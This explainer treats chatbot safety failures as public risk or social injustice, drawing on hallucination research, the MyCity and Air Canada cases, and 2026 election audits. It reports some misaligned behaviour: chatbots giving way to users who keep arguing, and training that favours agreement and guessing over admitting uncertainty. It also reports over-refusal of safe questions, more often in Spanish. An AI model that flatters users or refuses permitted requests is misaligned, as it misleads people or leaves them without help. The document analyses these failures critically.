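# Chatbot safety failures as public risk and as social injustice: misinformation, privacy loss and uneven impact on vulnerable users

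## What are the public-risk and social-justice ways of describing a chatbot failure?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run on a large language model, a statistical system trained on very large collections of text. People ask chatbots about illness, elections, legal trouble and homework, and many confide in them. Some answers are wrong, some encourage dangerous acts, and some products expose what users typed.

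Regulators, researchers and advocates describe chatbot failures in two main ways. The public-risk framing describes a failure by its total expected harm across a population. The social-justice framing describes it by who is harmed, whether they were already disadvantaged, and whether they had any say in the matter. A failure can look minor under one framing and grave under the other, so the choice of framing can determine what a company fixes first.

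### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of text to assign a probability to each possible continuation of a passage. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly with people's ratings of its answers, so that it responds to questions instead of merely continuing them. The model generates a reply one small piece at a time, sampling each piece from those that its training makes likely. This process does not check whether a statement is true, although many products now include a search tool that gives the model documents.

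For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They explain that birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, as it can with spelling. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. More generally, they prove that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly double its error rate when used to sort valid statements from invalid ones. Post-training leaves much of the problem in place because most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing when it doesn't know the answer.

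*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two further explanations. One is a mathematical proof that every language model will produce false output on some inputs. The other is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, which pushes training towards agreement. The paper also reports that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. Developers can therefore reduce confident errors, though probably not to zero.

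### The terms

A safety failure is chatbot behaviour, or handling of a chatbot's data, that exposes a person to harm. Such failures include wrong answers, harmful encouragement, leaks and over-refusal, which means declining to answer safe, useful questions. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. A chatbot spreads misinformation if it gives a voter last year's registration deadline. An example of privacy loss is a user asking about an HIV test and later finding the conversation in search engine results.

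Uneven impact means that some groups suffer more harm than others from the same system, whatever the cause. If a chatbot gives the wrong date for renewing food benefits, a poor household loses a month's groceries, while a comfortable one loses nothing. Unequal treatment by the model is a narrower problem, in which its answers differ depending on who the user seems to be. The food-benefits case involves no unequal treatment, since both households get the same wrong date.

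Responsibility for a chatbot failure often lies with more than one organisation, because the organisation that offers the product, called the deployer, often did not develop the model. A hospital with a chatbot on its website is a deployer, for instance. A deployment is a model used in a particular product, with its instructions, sources, interface and users. Outsiders commonly check a deployment with an audit, a structured test in which they put set questions to chatbots and score the answers. Exposure means how many people in a group see a chatbot's answers on a subject, and how often.

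### What each framing counts, and what it leads to

The idea of framing comes from the study of political communication. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more prominent, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. In one of his examples, a majority of the public supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, but a majority supported mandatory testing when the question stressed public health. He also recounts an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about an epidemic expected to kill 600 people. When a programme was described as saving 200 of them for certain, 72% of participants chose it. Only 22% chose the same programme when it was described as one under which 400 would die.

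Chatbot failures can be framed as public risk or as social injustice, a division much like the one in the AIDS survey. Someone who uses the public-risk framing multiplies the number of people exposed by the chance of harm and by its severity. They therefore look to incident counts, error rates and population studies for evidence, and tend to favor remedies that change the product for every user at once. Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, treats companion bots, which simulate friendship or romance, as a public health problem. She proposes that companies prove these products safe before release, as makers of drugs and medical devices must in the United States, and that the government be able to recall those already on sale. She thinks a recall power would have most of its effect simply by existing. A company that builds a safer, less addictive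 product today loses users to rivals, and a minimum standard for all companies would remove that disadvantage.

However, the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* from a Virginia legislative commission found little scientific support for causal claims about chatbots that hold across a population. If a regulator must show harm before acting, it has little basis for restricting a chatbot without that evidence. Bernstein's pre-market approval would shift the burden of proof to the company, which could not release the product until it had shown that it was safe.

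Civil-rights groups start with who is harmed. In their *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026), the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organisations, and its co-signatories object to systems that have steered landlords away from qualified Black and Latino renters and wrongly ended disabled people's benefits. They want independent bias audits as evidence. Their remedies include enforcement by federal and state authorities, a right for individuals to sue, and liability for disparate impact, which is when a practice falls harder on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The letter is mainly about systems that make or guide decisions on housing, jobs and public services. It applies less directly to chatbots, because a chatbot that misstates a benefit rule does not itself reject the claim.

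The two camps use different vocabulary but share more than it suggests. Bernstein wants regulators to judge software by its impact instead of its intended purpose, and the Leadership Conference wants courts not to require proof of intent. Both compare AI to other unsafe products. Bernstein also says adolescents are especially at risk, while the Leadership Conference argues in its letter that discrimination by AI harms everyone. Developers' own researchers use both framings, often in the same document.

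### Where the catalogues of harm come from

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), written largely at the AI company DeepMind, sorts 21 risks into six areas and marks each as observed or anticipated. It lists false medical or legal advice and leaks of private data alongside poorer performance for some social groups. The catalogue leaves out the benefits of language models, so it can't be used alone to judge whether a product does more good than harm. A later version was the starting framework for the classification in *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks.

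The vocabulary of the social-justice framing comes from research on bias. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on bias in language technology and sorted them using a distinction they trace to work from 2017. Allocative (or "allocational") harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between groups. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans or stereotypes a group, or fails to recognise that it exists. About a fifth of the papers gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many never explained whom the bias hurt. Blodgett and colleagues advised researchers to state which behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why, and to study the experience of the communities concerned.

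*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), a review of 172 sources, defines allocative harm to include withholding information from a disadvantaged group, so a chatbot can cause it without deciding who gets a loan or a job. The review adds three other types: quality-of-service harm, where a system works less well for some groups; interpersonal harm, such as harassment; and harm to society as a whole. The types overlap, so a tally by type can count one message several times. For example, a chatbot that misreads a user's dialect and gives a mocking, useless answer about housing aid does at least three types of harm. Shelby and colleagues warn that any taxonomy directs attention to some harms and away from others.

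### Who counts as vulnerable

A vulnerable user is someone more likely than others to be harmed by a given failure because of a trait, a situation or a lack of alternatives. This definition combines ideas that scholars have debated for decades.

The law has mostly treated vulnerability as a fixed trait. The European Union's directive on unfair commercial practices judges a sales method by its effect on an average, reasonably well-informed consumer, with an exception for identifiable groups whose infirmity, age or credulity makes them easier to exploit. Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, object that the exception covers only the consumer's own characteristics and ignores how often a person encounters the practice and how much it harms them. Research ethics often treats vulnerability the same way. It took the concept from the Belmont Report,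 a 1979 American document whose examples included racial minorities, the poor and the very sick. Grigis, Beretta and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability in research ethics*, reviewed 79 policy documents and found that they tend to list vulnerable groups without defining vulnerability. Ethics committees still prefer lists, which are easier to apply.

A rival account locates vulnerability in a person's situation. The bioethicist Florencia Luna describes it as layered. In her example, retold in *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration*, a woman is vulnerable because her country restricts women's reproductive rights, not simply because she is a woman, and she is more vulnerable if she is also poor and cannot read. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) apply this account to chatbots with the case of a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is mourning a spouse.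 A system with separate rules for the old, the ill and the isolated must apply either the strictest rule, which heavily restricts the person with the most needs, or the first rule that matches, which is arbitrary. The paper proposes that the system respond to the user's condition, the topic, the pattern of the relationship and the design of the product together. Group membership would still raise the level of caution, especially for children, because the danger to a child may never show in the text of a conversation. One drawback is that a product can respond to signs of distress only if it analyses intimate conversations for them.

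The legal theorist Martha Albertson Fineman goes further in *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008), arguing that vulnerability is a constant and universal part of being human and that scholars should study the institutions that shield some people better than others. Helberger and colleagues take a similar view of digital markets, where sellers can learn and exploit anyone's weak points, and they name chatbots among the tools. Critics reply that this makes the concept too broad, because if everyone is vulnerable, a company can no longer use the word to decide whom to protect first. In *Beyond Identities* (2012), Fineman grants that each person experiences the shared condition differently, which partly answers the criticism and brings her account close to Luna's.

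These accounts of vulnerability lead to different safeguards. Treating it as a fixed trait leads to age checks and special rules for listed groups, while treating it as situational leads to replies that change with the conversation. Fineman's view that everyone is vulnerable supports safer defaults for everybody. The public-risk framing tends to support the same defaults, although Fineman's purpose is a more equal society.

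### One failure, two repairs

A hypothetical example shows how the public-risk and social-justice framings differ. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users. In a year, a recurring error harms 1% of the 90 million users in a larger group and 3% of the 10 million in a smaller, poorer group. The company can afford only one repair. Fix A would halve the rate of harm in the larger group, and Fix B would cut the rate in the smaller group to 1%.

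| | Harmed, larger group | Harmed, smaller group | Total harmed | Ratio of rates, smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 900,000 (1%) | 300,000 (3%) | 1,200,000 | 3:1 |
| Fix A | 450,000 (0.5%) | 300,000 (3%) | 750,000 | 6:1 |
| Fix B | 900,000 (1%) | 100,000 (1%) | 1,000,000 | 1:1 |

Fix A averts 450,000 harms and Fix B averts 200,000. But under Fix A the poorer tenth of users would bear 40% of all the harm, up from 25%, while Fix B would close the gap between them and other users. If a harm to someone in the poorer tenth counts as *w* and a harm to anyone else counts as 1, Fix B is better when 200,000 × *w* exceeds 450,000, that is, when *w* is above 2.25.

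A weight above 2.25 could be justified in two different ways. The same error may do more damage to a person who has no savings and no doctor to correct it, in which case a careful public-risk analyst, who multiplies by severity, would also choose B. Or the damage may be equal, and the weight may express a moral view that harm to people who are already badly off matters more, which an analyst cannot derive from injury counts.

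The example also shows why critics distrust overall rates. After Fix A, the company could truthfully announce that its overall rate of harm had fallen from 1.2% to 0.75% without disclosing that the rate in the smaller group was still 3%. Real safeguards can create a similar problem. Weidinger and colleagues warn that measures against toxic speech can make a model work less well for some social groups, and Shelby and colleagues cite classifiers that tend to mark mentions of disability or of gay and transgender identities as toxic. A filter built on such a classifier might reduce abuse overall while blocking ordinary questions from the people it was meant to protect.

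Defenders of the public-risk framing can answer that it allows separate figures for each group, which epidemiologists routinely publish. This is a good answer to the charge of concealment, but it does not settle the choice. A planner who knows about the 3% and counts every harm equally still picks Fix A.

Equality as a goal has a difficulty of its own, which philosophers call the levelling-down objection. The company could also reach a ratio of 1:1 by making the chatbot worse for the larger group until the error harmed 3% of them too. Three million people would then suffer harm, and no one would be better off. Even Fix A, which hurts nobody, looks like a step backwards to someone who watches only the ratio. (How far a ratio can mislead is a question for the statistics of comparing groups.)

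Xu and colleagues describe a chatbot's blanket refusal to discuss a sensitive subject as "formally egalitarian" because it restricts all users in the same way. They argue that it deprives isolated users of support that benefits them and drives some of them to systems with less oversight. A comparable mistake occurred in medical research. Grigis and colleagues recount that early guidelines protected vulnerable people by sharply restricting their enrolment in clinical studies, which left them without options for care.

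People who use the social-justice framing can reply that it does not require equality regardless of the consequences. They can give priority to the worst-off group, or set a ceiling, say 1%, that no group's rate may exceed. Fix B passes both tests, while levelling down fails both because it does nothing for the worst-off group and puts every group above the ceiling. Someone must still choose the ceiling or the weight, and engineers cannot derive either from the data. People who use this framing therefore also ask whether those harmed had a say in the choice. In the example, ten million users have an obvious interest in whether the company sets *w* at 2 or at 3.

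## How does a model's mistake reach a person it harms?

A wrong answer does no harm until someone relies on it. The model generates the answer from its training and default behaviour, often with the help of documents that the product retrieves. The deployer's instructions and interface shape the answer, and the deployer's name makes it seem more authoritative. The user words the question, decides how far to trust the answer, and acts. An error can be introduced, become harder to notice, or be caught at each of these steps.

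New York City's MyCity chatbot failed at most of these steps. The city launched it in autumn 2023, on Microsoft's AI service, to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024, the newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY reported that it was advising owners to break the law.

### The steps, in one city's chatbot

Local law is difficult for a model that relies only on its training. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 current models, without internet access, on 1,042 questions about Colombian law. The best model got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness on written answers. Models whose answers scored higher for relevance tended to score lower for correctness, so a reader can't assume that a direct, on-topic answer is true. Developers can prevent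 some of these errors by training models to admit uncertainty, although, as Kalai and colleagues argue, most tests reward guessing.

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the product searches a chosen set of documents and passes the relevant passages to the model. This can correct an error left over from training, but it can also introduce errors if the documents are out of date or AI-generated, a problem that recurs with voter guides. Retrieval also fails if the search misses the right page or the model misreads it. Officials advertised MyCity as drawing on more than 2,000 city web pages. Yet when The Markup asked whether landlords had to accept tenants on rental assistance, the chatbot answered that they did not. Quartz pointed out that, according to the city's website, refusing these tenants had been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions.

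The deployer also decides which questions the chatbot should take. A narrow scope can prevent errors because the chatbot declines questions outside its subject, but it can also make the chatbot refuse questions it should answer. For the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), auditors asked the MyCity chatbot about business trash disposal. It replied that its knowledge covered only city government topics, but gave a detailed answer when they asked the same question again.

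Warnings are another common safeguard. After the first press reports, the city told visitors not to use the chatbot's answers as legal or professional advice. When reporters from The Markup then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes (*Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024).

The deployer's name can make people readier to act on a chatbot's answers and less inclined to check them, though it has no effect on how often the answers are wrong. A shopkeeper, for example, has good reason to believe the city about its own rules. Such a deployer is also well placed to catch errors, because it employs people who know the rules and could test the answers before release. City officials told the auditors that they did such testing, and the evidence they supplied was a one-page summary of a 2023 test.

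The user's wording matters as well. The auditors typed "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" and got no useful answer. When they changed the ending to "for 5 year old kid", they got a detailed one. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result. The auditors concluded that the fault might fall hardest on people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language. They inferred this from their own rephrasings and did not measure it on such users. (Whether answers also change with who the user seems to be is a separate question.)

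In the last step, someone acts on the answer. According to some of MyCity's answers, employers could take a cut of workers' tips and shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. An owner might check such an answer with an accountant or just follow it. If the owner followed the answer about tips, workers would lose money without having seen the answer or had a chance to doubt it. A count of harmed users would leave these workers out. But The Markup's evidence comes from test questions, so it doesn't show how many owners acted on the advice.

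### What became of MyCity

The city kept the chatbot online, the Associated Press reported (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot*). A spokesperson told Engadget (2024) that the chatbot was a clearly marked pilot and had already given thousands of people accurate answers. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the faults, and his chief adviser compared the chatbot to early online maps, which were also poor at first.

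That was a reasonable defence if the chatbot did improve, but the evidence for improvement is weak. In late 2025 the city claimed that more than 95% of answers were accurate. The auditors found that the city had divided by the wrong number of questions, and recalculated the figure for August 2025 as between 84.8% and 92.7%. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors stressed that 71% of the ratings were negative, while the city preferred a figure close to the share of all questions that drew a negative rating, about 2%. Neither percentage gives the share of dissatisfied users, because people who rate an answer may differ from those who don't.

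Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at around half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting and suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February, nearly two years after the errors became public. What should replace it is still an open question. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) describes a mayor under pressure both to expand the city's use of AI and to restrict it.

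### An error that ran the whole chain: Moffatt v. Air Canada

The record on MyCity mostly covers the chatbot's answers, with little on what happened to the people who received them. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, documents what happened to one customer after a chatbot gave him a wrong answer.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline did not accept applications after travel.

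The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, and Moffatt telephoned the airline that day, so there were two chances to catch the error. But the call was about the size of the discount, and there was no evidence that the agent mentioned when a customer had to apply. Moffatt bought two last-minute tickets at full price, applied for the refund within a week and spent months emailing the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides did not settle.

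The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and careless, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", an argument he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

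The decision has limited legal weight because, as Business Law Today notes, it does not come from a court. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved a language model at all. The tribunal's reasoning applies either way, because it rests on the airline's responsibility for its own website. But Moffatt recovered the money only by saving a screenshot and pursuing the matter for 15 months, which many people would not do over a few hundred dollars.

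The decision concerned the deployer, and developers' legal duties are a separate subject. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) examined the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek and found that none identified who in the company was accountable for responsible AI.

In March 2024, shortly before the MyCity story broke, New York's commissioner for small business services brought up the Air Canada case at a public panel and said, "That can't happen to government."

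### The chain as a product

Each step passes on only part of what reaches it, so the expected number of harmful cases is a product:

questions asked × share answered wrongly × share acted on × share not caught × chance of harm

Each share is a fraction of the cases that remain after the previous step. For example, "share acted on" means the share of wrong answers that people act on, which may differ from the share of all answers that they act on.

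Suppose two groups each ask the same chatbot a million questions. Only people in the first group have a second source, such as a lawyer in the family or a doctor they can call. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | With a second source | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Answered wrongly (5%) | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Acted on (40%) | 20,000 | 20,000 |
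| Not caught (10% and 50%) | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful (20%) | 400 | 2,000 |

The people without a second source suffer five times as much harm, even though the model treated both groups alike and an audit of its answers would find no difference between them. If they also have less money to recover from a mistake, so that an uncaught error harms them 40% of the time instead of 20%, they suffer 4,000 harms, ten times as many as the other group.

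The product can also be used to compare remedies. If the developer halves the error rate, harm falls to 200 cases in one group and 1,000 in the other, and the ratio stays at five to one. If a city instead opens a free helpline that cuts the share of uncaught errors in the second group from 50% to 25%, that group's total also falls to 1,000. The first group stays at 400, so the ratio drops to 2.5 to one. The helpline narrows the gap more, although it prevents 1,000 cases and the better model prevents 1,200.

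One weakness of the calculation is that it multiplies averages. People are unlikely to act on an absurd answer, so some errors are nearly harmless. But if a chatbot is wrong most often on the questions where a mistake does the most harm, multiplying the averages will understate the harm. For most real chatbots, outsiders can estimate the share of wrong answers far more easily than the later terms, which require following users to find out what they did.

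### How many people see these answers

The first term, the number of questions, depends on how many people use chatbots and how often. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). It found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though the wording of the question had changed. It also found that 24% used them daily.

| Use | Share of US adults |
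|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% |
| Medical advice | 20% |
| Diet and fitness information | 20% |
| News | 13% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Companionship | 4% |

More people read AI summaries at the top of search results (60%) than use chatbots, so some people see AI-written answers without choosing to consult a chatbot. Another 10% were not sure whether they read such summaries, so surveys can measure this exposure only roughly.

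Some of the groups that might suffer most from an error use chatbots less. According to the survey's full report, by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), 41% of lower-income adults use chatbots, compared with 66% of upper-income adults. Use also falls from 66% of adults under 30 to 23% of those aged 65 and over. Lower use offsets part of the disadvantage in the worked example. If the group without a second source asked 41 questions for every 66 from the other group, it would ask about 620,000 and be left with 6,200 uncaught errors instead of 10,000, which is still about three times the other group's 2,000. This comparison assumes that access to a second source rises with income and that users in both groups ask equally often, neither of which Pew measured.

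### Why many chatbots can be wrong together

This multiplication gives the expected number of mistakes, but 50,000 could mean 50,000 different mistakes or one mistake made 50,000 times. The difference matters to a user who checks an answer with a second chatbot, which may repeat the first one's error. ChatGPT alone reaches 44% of American adults, and many organisations build their own products on a few companies' models.

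Research on this problem began with decisions about people, mainly in hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In their model, two firms take turns hiring one person each from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate. They prove, under two conditions on the errors in rankings, that both firms can have good reason to choose the vendor even though they would make better hires overall if neither did. When the firms share a ranking, the second firm takes the next name on the same list and is exposed to the same mistakes, whereas its own evaluator would have ranked the candidates independently.

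In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) use the term "outcome homogenisation" for cases where the same individuals or groups get a bad result from every system they deal with. Their measure divides the share of people whom all the systems fail by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. For example, if three systems each fail 10% of people and the failures are unrelated, all three would fail one person in 1,000. If all three actually fail one person in 100, the measure is 10.

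In tests on credit and census records, Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples. The two sets of models had almost identical error rates, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the difference. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups. Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. In the image tests, failures overlapped most among models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

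Later work has confirmed that language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had made them. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this, since good models would agree on a correct answer that was marked wrong. Kim and colleagues also found shared errors when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, though they measured those errors against their own ratings, which are a matter of judgement.

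A second chatbot is therefore a weak check on the first. Suppose it is wrong on half the questions the first one gets wrong, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. The second chatbot would then confirm 30% of the first one's mistakes. If the wrong answers were random, it would confirm about 17%.

Researchers disagree about how much harm monoculture does, and one of the skeptics co-wrote the 2021 paper. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that it is "less problematic than its critics have supposed". In response to the worry about exclusion, they mainly argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. They take more seriously the objection that a shared system wastes information and tries out too few unfamiliar candidates. They also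 point out that firms can leave a poor shared system, which limits the damage. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

The argument from fixed jobs does not apply to chatbots that give information. One person getting a correct answer about a benefit deadline does not stop others from getting one, so a shared error can increase the number of people who are misinformed. The argument from choice is also weaker for chatbots, because a user may never learn that an answer was wrong, whereas a firm can track how its hires perform.

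Hedden and Raghavan also argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when the outcomes depend on one algorithm. This point applies better to chatbots, because a developer that corrects an error in a widely used model can correct it in many products at once. Each deployer still has to find and fix its own faults in retrieval or instructions, like some of MyCity's.

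## How reliable are chatbots on elections and voting?

Voting rules are difficult for chatbots because, in the United States, they differ between states and often between counties, and legislatures and courts change them from one election to the next. A model can easily repeat a rule that was correct two years ago, and a voter who follows it may discover the mistake too late to correct it.

At least six organisations tested chatbots on American election questions before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The share of answers they judged faulty ranged from 0% to 90%. The chatbots differed in quality, but much of that range comes from the questions the testers chose and what they counted as a fault.

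### An audit of six models in ten states

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. The study was carried out for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches disinformation and extremism. For each of ten states, it used 15 ordinary voter questions, such as whether a person can vote by mail, and five loaded questions built on false or misleading claims. It put each question to each model once in English and once in Spanish, with web search on, which produced 2,400 answers.

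The researchers first compiled a full answer to every ordinary question from official sources. An AI model flagged possible faults in the chatbots' answers, and seven analysts then assigned each answer to a category:

- accurate, specific and clear;
- incomplete or ambiguous, meaning that the core was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away;
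- outdated;
- inaccurate for some other reason, such as an invented requirement;
- a refusal to answer.

Of the 900 ordinary answers in English, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete and 12% were outdated or inaccurate. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, and Gemini followed with 84%. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%.

Chatbots were more likely to leave out some information when voters didn't know to ask for it. Utah asks people who vote by mail to write a four-digit identification number on the ballot, but officials still count a ballot without it if they can verify the signature. Of 12 answers to a question about this rule, 10 mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the number, and only four of those explained that officials could check the signature instead. A first-time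 voter is unlikely to know to ask about the rule.

The 71% applies only to the states studied, which the researchers chose partly because their rules had recently changed or were the subject of lawsuits. The researchers also reached five of the six models through the developers' programming interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the consumer apps have. In addition, a model can answer the same question differently on a second try.

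### The Arizona deadline

Arizona officials compare the signature on a mail ballot with the one on file. If they do not match, the voter has a few days to confirm, or "cure", the signature. Five of the six models, all but Gemini, gave the deadline as five business days after Election Day in at least one of the two languages. That had been the rule for elections that include a federal office, but a state law changed it to five calendar days for 2024 to 2026. The deadline in November 2026 was therefore Sunday the 8th, but a voter who trusted the outdated answer would have expected it on Tuesday the 10th.

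Asking a second chatbot would probably not have helped Arizona voters, since most chatbots made the same mistake. No model scored above 70% in Arizona, and the best and worst were only 23 points apart. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that clear, current information was hard to find online. Arizona officials could improve every chatbot's answers by making the current rule easier to find. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests that the problem there was the weaker models, so voters mostly need better ones.

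Outdated answers also vary in how much harm they can do. On Pennsylvania, every model warned in at least one language that officials could reject a mail ballot solely because the date on the envelope was missing or wrong, although a court had ruled against this in 2025. A voter who believes that warning will usually just take unnecessary care with the date. The Arizona error could lead someone to lose their vote, but the audit's categories don't distinguish between the two.

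### What Spanish-speaking voters got

All six models did worse in Spanish, where 55% of answers were accurate and complete, 16 percentage points below English. Muse Spark fell the most, from 61% to 38%, and GPT-5.5 the least, from 89% to 82%. Outdated or inaccurate answers rose from 12% to 18%, but omissions account for about 64% of the overall drop. A typical Spanish answer got the main point right but left out a deadline, an exception or some of the accepted identity documents, even though it was at least as long as the English one. When asked whether people can vote by mail, the models gave complete answers 42% of the time in Spanish, compared with 77% in English.

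This may be partly because the models sometimes answered without searching the web. Only a third of the answers that cited no source were complete, and in Spanish less than a tenth were. Literal translation added to the confusion, for example between a polling place and a county election office.

Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports a second study, which found different problems in Spanish. Her organisation, Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), commissioned the research, which covered seven chatbots and AI search products. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32% of Spanish questions about voting ended in a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. When Spanish answers cited official sources, only 15% of those citations led to a page in Spanish. Voters who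 read little English therefore face more errors and have a harder time catching them.

An overall accuracy rate would barely register this. If one voter in ten asked in Spanish, the combined score in the ISD audit would be 69.4%, less than two points below the English score. De la Fuente and colleagues want developers to treat the language gap as a priority in its own right. (Whether a gap of this size could be chance is a question for the statistics of comparing groups.)

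### False claims about fraud

The models did much better when a question contained a falsehood. They refuted the false claim in 91% of answers to English questions and 89% of answers to Spanish ones, and endorsed it in 1% and 2%. An AI model classified the answers, and the analysts checked a 5% sample.

Chatbots tend to give way to a user who keeps arguing, so single questions are an easy test. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, therefore had testers pose as believers in election conspiracy theories and repeatedly challenge the chatbots' replies. Its vice president, Lawrence Norden, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that every chatbot disputed every theory. But half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error. Norden said that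 many of the broken links in the responses pointed to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

These results probably overstate how reliable chatbots are, because journalists and officials have debunked the same stories about rigged machines and fake ballots for years, and the models can draw on that work. On a less settled subject, the illegal collection of other people's ballots in North Carolina, five of the six models in the ISD audit failed to refute a misleading question. The news-rating company NewsGuard tested chatbots on news in general and found in August 2025 that they repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year before, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026).

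In a Pew survey, 57% of people who use chatbots for news said that they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). The figure reflects only errors that they noticed or thought they noticed.

### Why the figures run from 0% to 90%

The 0% figure comes from States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers by an organisation that works on election law and security. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a verifiable factual error, but none did in January and February 2026. The study did not count omissions as errors. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, and it mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of answers. Google's written summaries mentioned that site 55.6%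 of the time, but around 2 February Google began replacing many of them with only a list of links, and none of those responses recommended the official site.

The choice of questions and products also mattered. States United ran its second round in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, which the ISD audit also covered. But it asked about basics such as registration and election dates, while ISD also asked about mismatched signatures and provisional ballots. It tested products from OpenAI and Google, whose models did best in the ISD audit.

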